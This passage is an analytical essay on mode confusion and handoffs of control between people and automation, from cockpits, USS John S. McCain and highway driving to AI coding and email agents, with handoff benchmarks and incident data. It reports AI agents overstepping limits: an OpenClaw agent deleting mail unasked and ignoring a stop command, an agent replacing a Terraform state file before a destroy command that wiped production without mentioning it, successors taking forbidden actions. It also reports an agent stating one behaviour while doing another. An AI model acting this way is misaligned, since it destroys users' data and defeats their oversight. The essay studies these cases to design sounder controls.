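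Ten crews were also observed over 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft. They soon mastered the basics, but even late in training they had trouble keeping track of uncommanded changes.

For the third study, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around problems found in the earlier work. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route.

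Unusual situations were much harder. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, will push the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, though three realised their mistake when asked about it directly. Only five pilots could predict both main mode indications during the takeoff. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals, which a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid a collision.

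Experience helped pilots avoid some errors. At least once, five of the six trainees entered a new target and then forgot to activate a mode that would achieve it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

These studies show that trained professionals can operate automation successfully every day and still have serious gaps in their understanding of its modes. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The studies also suggest that surveys underestimate the problem, because people can't report gaps they don't know about.

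The studies can't show how often mode confusion occurs in flight. Only 15% of the pilots answered the questionnaire, perhaps those with more to report, and the simulated flight was full of situations chosen to cause trouble. The pilots only described how they would abandon a takeoff, and some said they would have held the throttles back by hand. Several of the questions also tested general knowledge of the system. A pilot who doesn't know how to leave a mode may still know which mode is active, so by the definition used here some of the failures came from lack of knowledge rather than mode confusion. Sarter and Woods attribute the difficulties to both.

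### AI agents and their modes

Many AI agents now have declared modes. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta et al., 2026) notes that Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools have a plan mode, in which the agent works out a plan with the user before carrying it out. Other settings determine whether the agent has to ask before acting. All the causes of mode confusion in cockpits can arise here. Given the same instruction, an agent may propose a database change in one mode and make it in another. In a system like Azure's, where the level of autonomy depends on the category of incident, reclassifying an incident could change what the agent may do even if nobody changed a setting.

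However, an agent's mode is a weaker guide to its behaviour than an autopilot's is. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, a 2025 experiment, included a setting in which the agent asked the user before sending a message only if it detected potentially sensitive information. A user could know that this setting was on and still not know whether the agent would ask before sending the next message. Users may not realise how weak a guide the mode is. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research in which people commonly expected an assistant's use of tools to follow fixed rules, such as a decision tree.

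In the formal model, δ(s, e) gives a single next state. For an agent, it would have to give a set of possible actions, and nobody can specify in advance which one the agent will choose. An engineer who correctly identifies the mode can therefore still mispredict the action, and this error is not mode confusion.

A mode can still set reliable limits if software enforces them. Kumar and colleagues built a plan mode for an agent that works on spreadsheets. In early trials, a single agent had instructions for both planning and editing, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet in plan mode. The researchers replaced it with two agents and gave the planning agent no editing tools. A user who saw that plan mode was on could then be sure that the agent could not edit the spreadsheet.

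Model checking could probably verify limits of this kind. Rushby deliberately allows his model more behaviour than the real system has, because if the looser model never breaks a safety condition, the real system won't either. An analyst could likewise assume that an agent may use any tool available in its current mode, in any order, and check whether any of the resulting actions would surprise an engineer who knew only the mode. For the act-alone mode, this check would produce a very long list of possible surprises, which would describe that mode accurately.

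The way an agent changes modes also needs care. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes got stuck in plan mode, where it could only read, until somebody intervened. An engineer who had approved the plan and turned to other work would have thought the work was under way. In Kumar and colleagues' design, only the user can switch from planning to execution, by pressing a button, and a prominent control shows the current mode.

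Asking an agent which mode it is in is a poor substitute for a control that displays the mode, because the agent's answer may not match its behavior. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent said it would reply only by email while it was posting related content in a public channel. The display should take its information from the software that enforces the mode.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether users know which mode an agent is in. Kumar and colleagues tested their plan mode on 24 people, but compared the participants' requests, spreadsheets and preferences, not their beliefs about the mode. The nearest evidence is in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), for which 20 computer science students carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages and change files. Eight were surprised that the agent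 had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. All 20 remarked that it had emailed a professor without asking first, including one who admitted having told it to send the email once it was written.

Some of these students may have believed the agent would ask before acting, which would be mode confusion. But the researchers asked what the students wanted, not which mode they thought the agent was in. The researchers interpret the reaction to the email as "delegation regret", in which people understand what the agent did but wish it had asked permission.

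*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of failures, using 163,487 Reddit posts and a study of 73 experienced users. The users judged the more severe failures to be harder to notice. This fits the pilots' unawareness of their own gaps, but it reflects users' opinions about many kinds of failure and does not measure how often people mistake an agent's mode.

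Sarter and Woods's method would work for AI agents with little change. Researchers could give on-call engineers a simulated outage, let the agent's mode change partway through, and include a task that an engineer would do differently depending on the mode. The agent's logs would show the true mode, and the engineer's actions would suggest which mode the engineer believed the agent was in.

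## Not knowing who holds control

In one kind of mode confusion, the mistaken belief is about who is acting. A driver thinks the car is steering when it isn't, or an engineer thinks the agent is handling the database when the agent is waiting for the engineer to do it. The harm depends on both this belief and the other party's belief about who is acting.

### Four combinations of belief

Suppose the web service in the 2 a.m. example needs a failover. The engineer thinks either "I have it" or "the agent has it". The agent's instructions and notes either assign the failover to the agent or leave it to the engineer, which is enough to count as the agent's "belief" here.

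| | Agent: "I have it" | Agent: "The engineer has it" |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: "I have it" | Overlap: both act | Agreement: the engineer acts |
| Engineer: "The agent has it" | Agreement: the agent acts | Gap: nobody acts |

A human operator and an AI agent can both take control of a task even if the company's rules assign it to only one of them. If neither is working on the task, they can find this hard to notice, because each sees nothing happening and can suppose that the other is still working on it.

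The operator and the agent can also agree about who holds control and both be wrong. On a web service this hardly matters, since either party's commands take effect. But some systems have a switch that connects only one party's controls at a time, so both beliefs have to match the switch. Each party can believe that either one holds control, and the switch has two positions, which makes eight combinations. Both beliefs are correct in only two of them. In two others, the parties agree on the wrong holder. One then works disconnected controls while the other leaves working controls alone, so the effect on the process is the same as in a gap.

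### USS John S. McCain

A switch of this kind contributed to a collision near Singapore on 21 August 2017, when the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), concluded that the crew could have steered the ship at every moment but did not know which station controlled the steering.

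The USS John S McCain had five steering stations, and only one at a time controlled the rudders. In the computer-assisted modes, sailors at both stations had to act to transfer steering from one to the other. In backup manual mode, according to Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau in *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), any station could take control without permission from the one that had it. This was meant to let sailors elsewhere steer at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

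According to Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica, the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, preferred backup manual mode because the navigation system had raised 63 alerts that month, mostly about the steering, and he had stopped trusting its automated functions. At about 5:19 a.m. Sanchez saw the helmsman struggling to manage course and speed together. He told the helmsman to keep the steering and had a second sailor, at the neighbouring "lee helm" station, take over the speed. During the change, somebody moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The three sailors closest to the controls all denied doing so, and the NTSB thinks the lee helm station probably took the steering unilaterally.

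The times below come from the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The last column is partly inferred from what the sailors said and did.

| Time | Event | Station with the steering | Who the bridge thought was steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm | Lee helm | The helmsman |
| About 5:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering | Lee helm | Nobody |
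| 5:23:01 | Sailors at the stern take control | Stern | Probably still nobody |
| 5:23:16 | A sailor on the bridge presses an override button | Helm | The stern |
| 5:23:27 | The stern takes control again | Stern | The stern |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide | Stern | The stern |

At first both sailors wrongly thought the helmsman was steering. The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder against the current. When steering control moved away from his wheel, the rudder centred and the ship began to drift left. He turned his wheel slightly each way, and nothing happened.

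Once the helmsman reported a loss of steering, the case became a gap, because he knew he wasn't steering and the lee helmsman didn't know that he himself could steer. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, not that someone else had it. This probably made the gap last longer, because people who suspect a fault try to repair it instead of asking who has control.

The gap lasted about two minutes, although the emergency procedure could have closed it in seconds. The procedure's first step was to press a red override button at the helm, which would have brought the steering back there. Soule's blog post *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, which summarises the official reports, says the helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern. The officer in charge skipped the step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode, but by then the lee helm had taken the steering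 in a computer-assisted mode. In a finding reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB said that pressing the button when the helmsman lost steering would probably have prevented the collision.

Two minutes later, somebody on the bridge did press the button, intending to send control to the stern. The sailors at the stern already had control, and pressing the button took it away from them for 11 seconds, during which the crew again all believed that the wrong station had control.

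Confusion about the steering was only one cause. Moving the speed controls had unlinked the two propellers, and the lee helmsman unknowingly slowed only the left one, which tightened the turn. An unintended left rudder order from the stern then delayed the recovery. The NTSB said the probable cause was poor Navy oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures, but it also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely. Fatigue also contributed. Soule notes that the 14 people on watch had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous day.

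Everyone who was confused about who had control was human, so the accident is not direct evidence about AI agents. But the ship's software let control move without either sailor realising it. Software that passes control between an engineer and an agent could easily have the same weakness.

### Drivers who misjudge who is driving

In a car that can drive itself some of the time, the car's mode determines who has control. Unless the car malfunctions, its record of the mode is correct, so any mistake about who has control is the driver's. That mistake produces either a gap, where neither is driving, or an overlap, where both try to.

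Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 people driving a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes each. Besides manual driving, the car offered two levels of automation. At Level 2, it kept its speed and lane, but the driver had to watch the road and remained responsible. At Level 3, available only on certain stretches, it appeared to do all the driving, and the driver could do something else until prompted to take over. A person hidden in the back seat actually did the Level 3 driving. All 16 participants regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control, and the researchers introduced the Volvo much as a dealer would.

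Some drivers switched off Level 2 without meaning to. Some lost track of the mode after leaving Level 3, and some were confused about the current mode at other times. Touching the brake, or holding down the accelerator for long enough, switched Level 2 off and returned the car to manual driving, so a driver who didn't notice could be relying on a car that had stopped steering. Leaving Level 3 also returned the car to manual driving, so a driver who expected it to drop only to Level 2 would have had less help than they thought.

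A sample of 16 can show that these errors happen, but it is too small to give a useful estimate of how often. Kim and colleagues also use "mode confusion" broadly, to include drivers who know the mode but are unsure of their responsibilities in it. A driver who knows it is their turn to drive may still be slow to take over, which is a different problem from not knowing who holds control.

Other research has found both kinds of error. In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), Wilson and colleagues observed 21 drivers in a partially automated car on a public highway. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, drivers sometimes created a gap by thinking the automation was on when it was off and the main driving tasks were theirs. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Banks and colleagues in which drivers did not realise that the autopilot was engaged, although the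 display showed it. This was an overlap, like Degani's surprise on the exit ramp, when he thought he alone was controlling the speed. Overlaps in cars are perhaps the milder problem, because the driver is at least paying attention.

Having more than one level of automation seems to add to the confusion. In a 2018 comparison by Feldhütter's group, alternating between two levels led to more mode errors than having only one. Many owners seem to misunderstand even a single level. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety showed 1,260 owners of partially automated cars a video in which a driver steers across the lane by hand while the automation is on. According to Cars.com's *Partial Driving Automation May Be Teaching Drivers Wrong Behaviors*, owners tended to think their own car would keep helping to steer when they did this, even if it wouldn't. The survey did not measure how they behaved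 on the road.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, used an OpenClaw agent to clean up her email. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages without asking and carried on after she used her phone to tell it to stop. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her account of running to the computer that hosted the agent and killing all its processes.

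Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which can leave things out. Yue wrote that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox". A real inbox probably contains far more text, which would make compaction more likely.

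Before the compaction, Yue decided whether to delete a message, and the agent acted accordingly. Afterwards, she still thought the decision was hers, but the agent was making it itself, having switched from proposing to acting without any announcement. The case therefore falls in the overlap cell of the table.

This change would have been harder to detect than a change in an autopilot, because no setting changed. The rule existed only as a sentence in the text the model was working from. The agent could hardly have announced the change either, since a summary that omits an instruction may leave no sign that the instruction existed.

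Yue's false belief ended when she saw the deletions. She now knew the agent was acting, but her stop command didn't stop it. The command was a message to the agent, so it could work only if the agent read it and complied. It is unclear why it failed. The agent may not have processed the message until it had finished other work, or it may have processed it and continued anyway. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

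The evidence for this is Yue's own posts and screenshots. IBTimes UK reports that thousands of messages were deleted, while the OECD's AI-generated entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, reports hundreds, but the quoted posts give no number. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", which fairly describes her overconfidence but doesn't explain why a stop command should depend on the program it is meant to stop.

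### A permanent display

Showing at all times who has control is not always enough to prevent confusion. On the McCain, each of the two consoles named the station that had the steering, in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary print. Miller and colleagues report that neither sailor realised what this meant for them during the emergency.

The helmsman most urgently needed to know that his wheel was disconnected. A large warning on his own screen might have helped, because he would not have had to infer this from the name of a station.

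In *Mind Over Matter* (2025), the Gothenburg researchers Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson analyse what appear to be the same 16 drives. Each person used one display on the way out and another on the way back. One gave only the most relevant information for each mode, while the other was more explicit about what the car could do and what the driver was responsible for. Mode confusion and other errors occurred with both, and the researchers conclude that drivers' preconceptions about automated cars were a major cause.

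The researchers did not set out to measure which display was more effective, so the second may have reduced the errors. But it did not eliminate them, although they had designed it to. A display can correct a belief only if people look at it and understand it, and drivers who already think they know how the car works may do neither.

A display would have helped Yue only if the agent had been built differently. A display that repeated her instruction would have kept showing "asks first" while the agent deleted her mail. Software would have had to enforce the rule, as it does in Kumar and colleagues' plan mode, so that compaction could not remove it. For example, the mail tool could have blocked every deletion she had not approved.

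### Announced changes

The strictest kind of announcement delays a change of control until both parties confirm it, as the McCain's computer-assisted modes did. Those modes would probably have prevented the first transfer of steering, and the NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use them except in emergencies.

The exception is necessary because a damaged station can't confirm anything, and neither can a crashed agent or a sleeping engineer. But a system can let someone take control without permission and still announce the transfer. The McCain's software could have let any station take the steering at once while sounding an alarm at the station that lost it. The helmsman would then have known immediately that his steering had gone to the lee helm, instead of having to discover from the wheel that something was wrong. Saying "I have it" aloud, as pilots do, helps with an intended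 transfer but can't reveal an unintended one.

Both displays in the Gothenburg car came with sounds, but drivers still became confused about which mode the car was in. A driver who hears a sound may know that something has changed but not what they now have to do.

For Yue's agent, the announcement would have had to come from the software that did the compacting. Before shortening the conversation, that software could pause the agent, list the user's standing instructions and have the user confirm whether they still apply. This would have helped if Yue was there to answer, and otherwise the agent would have waited. Frequent pauses would be a nuisance in long tasks, so it may be reasonable to limit them to agents that can delete or send things.

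### Taking control

Browser agents, which operate websites for their users, often let users take over. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and distinguished interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user works directly in the agent's environment. With OpenAI's Operator, for example, a user could take over the browser to sign in to a website and then return control to the agent.

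Feng and colleagues point out that such a control must handle actions already in progress. The agent might abandon its current step or finish it, and either could leave the user with half-completed work. In Yue's case, a stop button that let the agent finish its step would have helped little if that step was deleting a long list of messages. A button that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would have had much the same effect as killing the processes, and she could have pressed it on her phone.

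The review also describes a "watch mode", in which an agent requires the user to supervise while it works on a sensitive site, such as a bank or an email service. This could in principle have kept Yue at the screen when the deletions began. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that requiring people to watch doesn't ensure that they pay attention.

Users also have to understand what taking control means. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents use Operator and another agent, Manus, for two everyday tasks each. When Operator was making slides, it repeatedly asked users to "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides. At least one participant thought this was a request to make the slides, and another complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". These users were right that it was their turn, but they thought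 they had to do the whole task when Operator only needed them to sign in. The table applies only when control means the same thing to the user and the agent, so it doesn't cover this case.

Operator also sometimes froze without an error message when a website blocked it. Some users didn't realise anything was wrong and kept waiting. A takeover button can't help users who don't know there is a reason to press it, so the software also needs to report when an agent has stalled. Others wanted controls they couldn't find, such as a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails". The participants were novices, and these faults may be gone now that Operator has become part of another product.

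The McCain's red button was also a takeover control. Pressing it at a station brought control there, as designed, but many sailors thought it sent control away. The Operator user who misread "Take Over" made a similar mistake. Labels that describe the result, such as "Steer from here" on the ship and "Sign in, then return to the agent" in the browser, would probably prevent some of these errors.

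Practice would help as well. In 2018 the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews knew how to transfer control between stations. People who use agents could rehearse by telling the agent to stop partway through a harmless task and checking that it does. Yue learned from weeks of success with a test inbox that the agent could do the job, but because nothing went wrong, she had no reason to try the stop command.

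## Handoffs and how they fail

A handoff passes on both control of a system and knowledge of what the previous holder was doing with it. Control is of limited use without that knowledge. In the 2 a.m. example, suppose the agent has taken one server out of use and is rolling back the latest release on the other nine when the engineer takes over. An engineer who doesn't know about the rollback may restart a server in the middle of it, or spend ten minutes wondering why the servers are running different versions.

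### The parts of a handoff

American emergency services use the Incident Command System to settle who directs the response to a fire or a flood. *Transfer of Command*, a training sheet for the system, lists eleven subjects on which the outgoing commander must brief the new one, including what has happened so far, the current plan, any constraints and the delegation of authority. Some of the others, such as facilities, hardly matter for a web service. A handoff between a person and an agent needs at least five parts: the authority itself, the state of the system, the actions still in progress, the plan, and an acknowledgement from the receiver.

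Someone can hand over authority verbally and still keep acting. *You have the flight controls*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes a candidate in a practical exam whose hands and feet crept back to the controls while the other pilot was flying. The other pilot could feel his inputs and never got him to let go completely. An AI agent would do much the same if it told an engineer that they now had control of the database but didn't cancel a retry it had scheduled earlier.

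Before the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died, nobody told the night shift that a standby pump was missing its relief valve, according to *Process Safety*, from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). The day shift had removed the valve for testing and had not refitted it by 6 p.m., so a loosely fitted metal plate covered the open pipe. Little physical evidence survived, but the official inquiry thought the first explosion most likely came from condensate, mainly propane, leaking past that plate. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that as little as 30 kg would have been enough.

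Unfinished work can be just as hard to see. In September 1991 a Continental Express airliner broke up over Texas, killing all 14 people on board. The night before, mechanics had started work on the front edges of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. An inspector helping them removed screws from the top of the tail, according to *Embraer EMB-120RT*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After the shift changed, the new shift finished the right side, but nobody had entered the work on the left side in the turnover log or mentioned it to the new supervisor. The aircraft flew the next day without the 47 screws that should have held the top of the left edge. According to the accident findings, which the FAA (2022) has republished, the cause was a breakdown in procedures that failed to detect the incomplete work. The tail was about 20 feet up, so the missing screws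 were probably hard to see from the ground.

A version of this problem arises when one software agent takes over from another. *Do Not Restart* (2026) divides what the successor inherits into fixed progress, which it must preserve, and open work, which it must finish. For example, if the first agent has already made a payment, a successor that starts again from the original request may make it again.

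*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 739 invented tasks of this kind. In one type, an agent had already updated the address on a customer's order, and the successor had to report the change without making it again. Some successors received the end of the earlier conversation, and others received a structured summary of the same length that listed facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. All six models met every requirement of a task more often with the summary. GPT-5.4 did so on 44.7% of tasks with the end of the conversation, 52.1% with the summary and 57.9% with the whole history. The scoring was strict, since each task had between eight and 17 requirements and missing one meant failure, and there are stronger models now. The results still suggest that a successor can miss something even when it has the full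 record.

When the plan is missing, the receiver has to work out what the previous party was trying to do. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured this extra work by interrupting a coding agent at 181 points in its work on 75 real software problems. A successor then continued from the same files, with or without some record of the earlier work. Across three successor models, a record cut the median number of steps by 20% to 59%. Successors without one needed the most steps when the first agent had just seen a test fail and changed the code in response, because the files contained the change but not the failure that explained it. Records had a smaller and less consistent effect on whether the successor solved the problem. During an outage, the service would stay down longer while the newcomer caught up.

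KC and Budathoki's structured notes had fixed fields for the changed files, the test evidence, the uncertainties, the risk of rolling back and the way to verify the result. The conditions in a plan can also weaken during a handoff. In experiments reported in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent correctly found that a task lacked a required approval, a second wrote the handoff, and a third acted on it without seeing the original policy. The handoff often still mentioned the approval but treated it as a formality. In one comparison, the third agent chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Restating the missing approval only reduced this to 73.4%, whereas adding an explicit label that the task must stop reduced it to zero.

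The contrast is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the acting agent's rules didn't count caveats as a reason to stop. A different prompt, which had the agent check for authorisation, cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6% with the same weakened handoffs. But an engineer writing a note for an agent can't be sure how it has been prompted, so "Do not order a failover until the standby has caught up" is safer than "the standby may be behind".

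Without the fifth part, the acknowledgement, the giver can't know whether any of the rest arrived. An agent that escalates and stops work may then leave the service unattended. Current products seem weak here. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at customer-service agents from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that pass a conversation to a human representative. All three products supply the history or a summary of it, but their documentation describes no check that the representative has understood it. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes a protocol in which an agent that expects to fail passes on the conversation, the partial results, the state of the task and an explanation of why it is handing over. The protocol's two components, the context and the explanation, don't require the person to confirm anything.

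### The exchange of flight controls

Pilots who share a cockpit have a short procedure for transferring control, which deals mainly with authority and acknowledgement. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* recommends that an instructor and a learner agree on it before the flight and make three calls whenever control changes hands. The table shows the calls for an instructor giving control to a learner. The last column is an inference from the procedure.

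| Call | Speaker | If the other pilot misses it |
|---|---|---|
| "You have the flight controls" | Instructor | The instructor keeps flying |
| "I have the flight controls" | Learner | Both hold the controls for a moment |
| "You have the flight controls" | Instructor | The learner flies, unsure whether the instructor has let go |

The procedure also includes a visual check that the other person has the controls. When handing control back, the learner stays on the controls until the instructor claims them. A missed call can therefore result in both people flying for a few seconds, but someone should always be flying.

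In the FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), an instructor who has to step in at once takes the controls first and then calmly announces it, reversing the usual order. The learner should let go, because a frightened learner can be strong enough to fight the instructor for the controls. The FAA justifies the whole procedure by citing "numerous accidents" in which pilots misunderstood who had control, but it gives no figures. The case for the three calls therefore rests on experience and logic, not on a measured reduction in accidents.

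The calls contain no information about the aircraft's state or the plan. They can be this short because both pilots see the same instruments and the same view outside, and usually know what the lesson is about.

An agent can output "I have control" without anything changing, so its claim would have to be a command to the gateway through which both parties' changes pass. When the engineer claims the database, for instance, the gateway would record the engineer as the holder, withdraw the agent's permission to change the database, and confirm the handoff to both. Either party could then check whose commands the gateway was accepting, as pilots check who has control by looking across the cockpit.

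The agent would also have to stay responsible for the task after offering it, until somebody claimed it. With a web service, this might mean finishing the current step and watching the graphs without starting anything new. The agent would also need instructions for what to do if nobody claimed the task within a few minutes, such as paging a second engineer.

### The transfer of incident command

When several people work on an outage, an incident commander usually directs them. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, bases this role on the emergency services' Incident Command System. The commander assigns the work, holds every role they have not delegated, and keeps a live incident document that several people can edit at once.

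The chapter describes how to hand over command at the end of a working day. The outgoing commander first briefs the new one, by phone or video if they are in different places. Once the new commander is fully informed, the outgoing one asks, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the new commander firmly accepts. Everyone else working on the incident then hears about the change. In the chapter's invented example, the commander starts looking for replacements at 5 p.m. and updates the document, the team holds a short conference call at 5:45, and command passes to a sister office at 6.

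This covers all five parts. The briefing and the document convey the state, the work in progress and the plan, and the question and answer transfer authority and confirm the transfer. Telling everyone else matters because they also have to know whose instructions to follow. At PagerDuty, which sells on-call software, the old commander announces the transfer on the call and the new one then introduces themself, according to the company's *Incident Commander*.

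An agent handing over command would need to write the briefing from the record of its tool calls rather than from its memory of the session, which may be a summary with gaps. The briefing should list each operation the agent has started and whether that operation has finished. The agent would then have to wait for the recipient to answer, and tell other engineers and agents about the change. A ticket comment that nobody has to answer meets only some of these requirements.

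A person who accepts command at 6 p.m. will normally remember at 7 p.m. what they accepted, but an agent may not. If its software shortens the conversation or starts a new session, the agent may continue the work with no record of what it accepted earlier. The software should therefore store the accepted briefing outside the conversation and reload it whenever either happens.

"Okay" is also a weak test of understanding, for people as well as agents. A better test would have the receiver state what is still running, what must not happen and what comes next. An engineer could do this in two sentences. If the receiver is an agent, software could compare its list of running operations with the gateway's record and refuse the transfer if they differed. Such a check takes time, and the UK Health and Safety Executive's guidance on shift handover advises giving a handover as much time and resource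 as it needs. At 2 a.m. a team may prefer a thirty-second version covering only the unfinished actions and the prohibitions.

People sometimes take over without meaning to. PagerDuty's guide discusses a senior executive who joins the call and starts giving orders that contradict the commander's. The commander asks, "Do you wish to take over command?" If the executive says yes, the commander announces the transfer to everyone. Otherwise, the executive has to stop interfering. An agent's gateway could show the same question to an engineer who starts typing commands while the agent is in charge. The engineer would then have to choose between supervising and taking over, instead of drifting into sharing control with the agent as a peer. The engineer's arrival alone should not transfer control. FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview*, a training unit from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, points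 out that a more qualified person's arrival doesn't necessarily change who is in command.

### The Grigorev incident

The loss of Alexey Grigorev's live database, described earlier as a case of permission without authority, also involved a series of poor handoffs. Grigorev recounts it in unusual detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its destroy command deletes every resource listed there.

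At about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, Grigorev began deploying a new website from a new computer. Claude Code had advised him to keep the site separate from his course platform, but he had added it to the platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began creating everything again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

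While the agent was deleting them, Grigorev copied over an archive from his old computer that contained the old state file. He thought the cleanup was done, so he pointed the agent to the archive to compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would use the destroy command because that would be cleaner than deleting resources one by one. That seemed logical to him, so he let it continue. By about 11 p.m. the platform's database, network and servers were gone, along with the automatic backups he had been counting on.

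At least four things changed hands that evening without a proper confirmation.

| What passed | What nobody confirmed |
|---|---|
| The Terraform setup, from the old computer to the new one | That the state file had come with it |
| The cleanup, from Grigorev to the agent and back | That the agent had finished |
| The archive, from Grigorev to the agent | That the agent would use it only for comparison |
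| The decision to destroy, from the agent to Grigorev and back | Which resources the command would now delete |

The archive did the most harm because it changed what the destroy command would delete. With the newer state file, the command should have removed only what Terraform had just created, but with the older one it applied to the live platform. Grigorev approved the command based on a state that no longer existed, much as a pilot might turn a familiar dial after the autopilot has changed modes.

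Before destroying anything, Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for somebody to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips this confirmation. The list would have included the production database, and he might well have recognised it.

He gave a slightly different version in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He says there that he had explicitly told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. He also says the agent had finished deleting when he brought the archive across, but later in the interview he says he made a mistake by mentioning the archive before checking that the work was finished. If the instruction was as clear as he remembers, the agent's authority was well defined, and the failure was in how information about the state file was shared.

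Grigorev writes that the incident "was my fault" because he let the agent run Terraform commands he should have reviewed, relied on backups he had never fully tested, and left the database too easy to delete. He told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude for running a command he saw and didn't stop.

This seems right as a statement of responsibility, since the agent can't be held responsible, but it is less complete as an explanation of what happened. Grigorev also says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run the destroy command. One person doing both steps would have known about both, but here the agent replaced the file and Grigorev approved the deletion without knowing that. Because the agent had done the first step and proposed the second, it was in a better position than Grigorev to notice the danger,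 and its failure to mention the replacement was a serious error.

Two of the changes Grigorev has made since then deal directly with the handoffs. The state file is now in shared online storage, so nobody has to move it from one computer to another. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands; Grigorev reviews each plan and runs them himself. This takes back some of the time the agent saved, but he now has to carry out any deletion he approves.

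### Failed handoffs in incident databases

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to sort handoff failures. It draws on two public collections of news reports about AI, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Wang and colleagues searched them by product name, by the tag "agentic" and by words in the titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept 695 after excluding cases with no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

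Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 of these incidents and grouped similar ones. After more than 16 rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes, and an incident could have more than one. They also coded each incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each contribution the agent made, or high autonomy if the agent took the lead. To test the scheme, both coded the same 139 incidents independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

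| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | 54 |
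| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | 38 |

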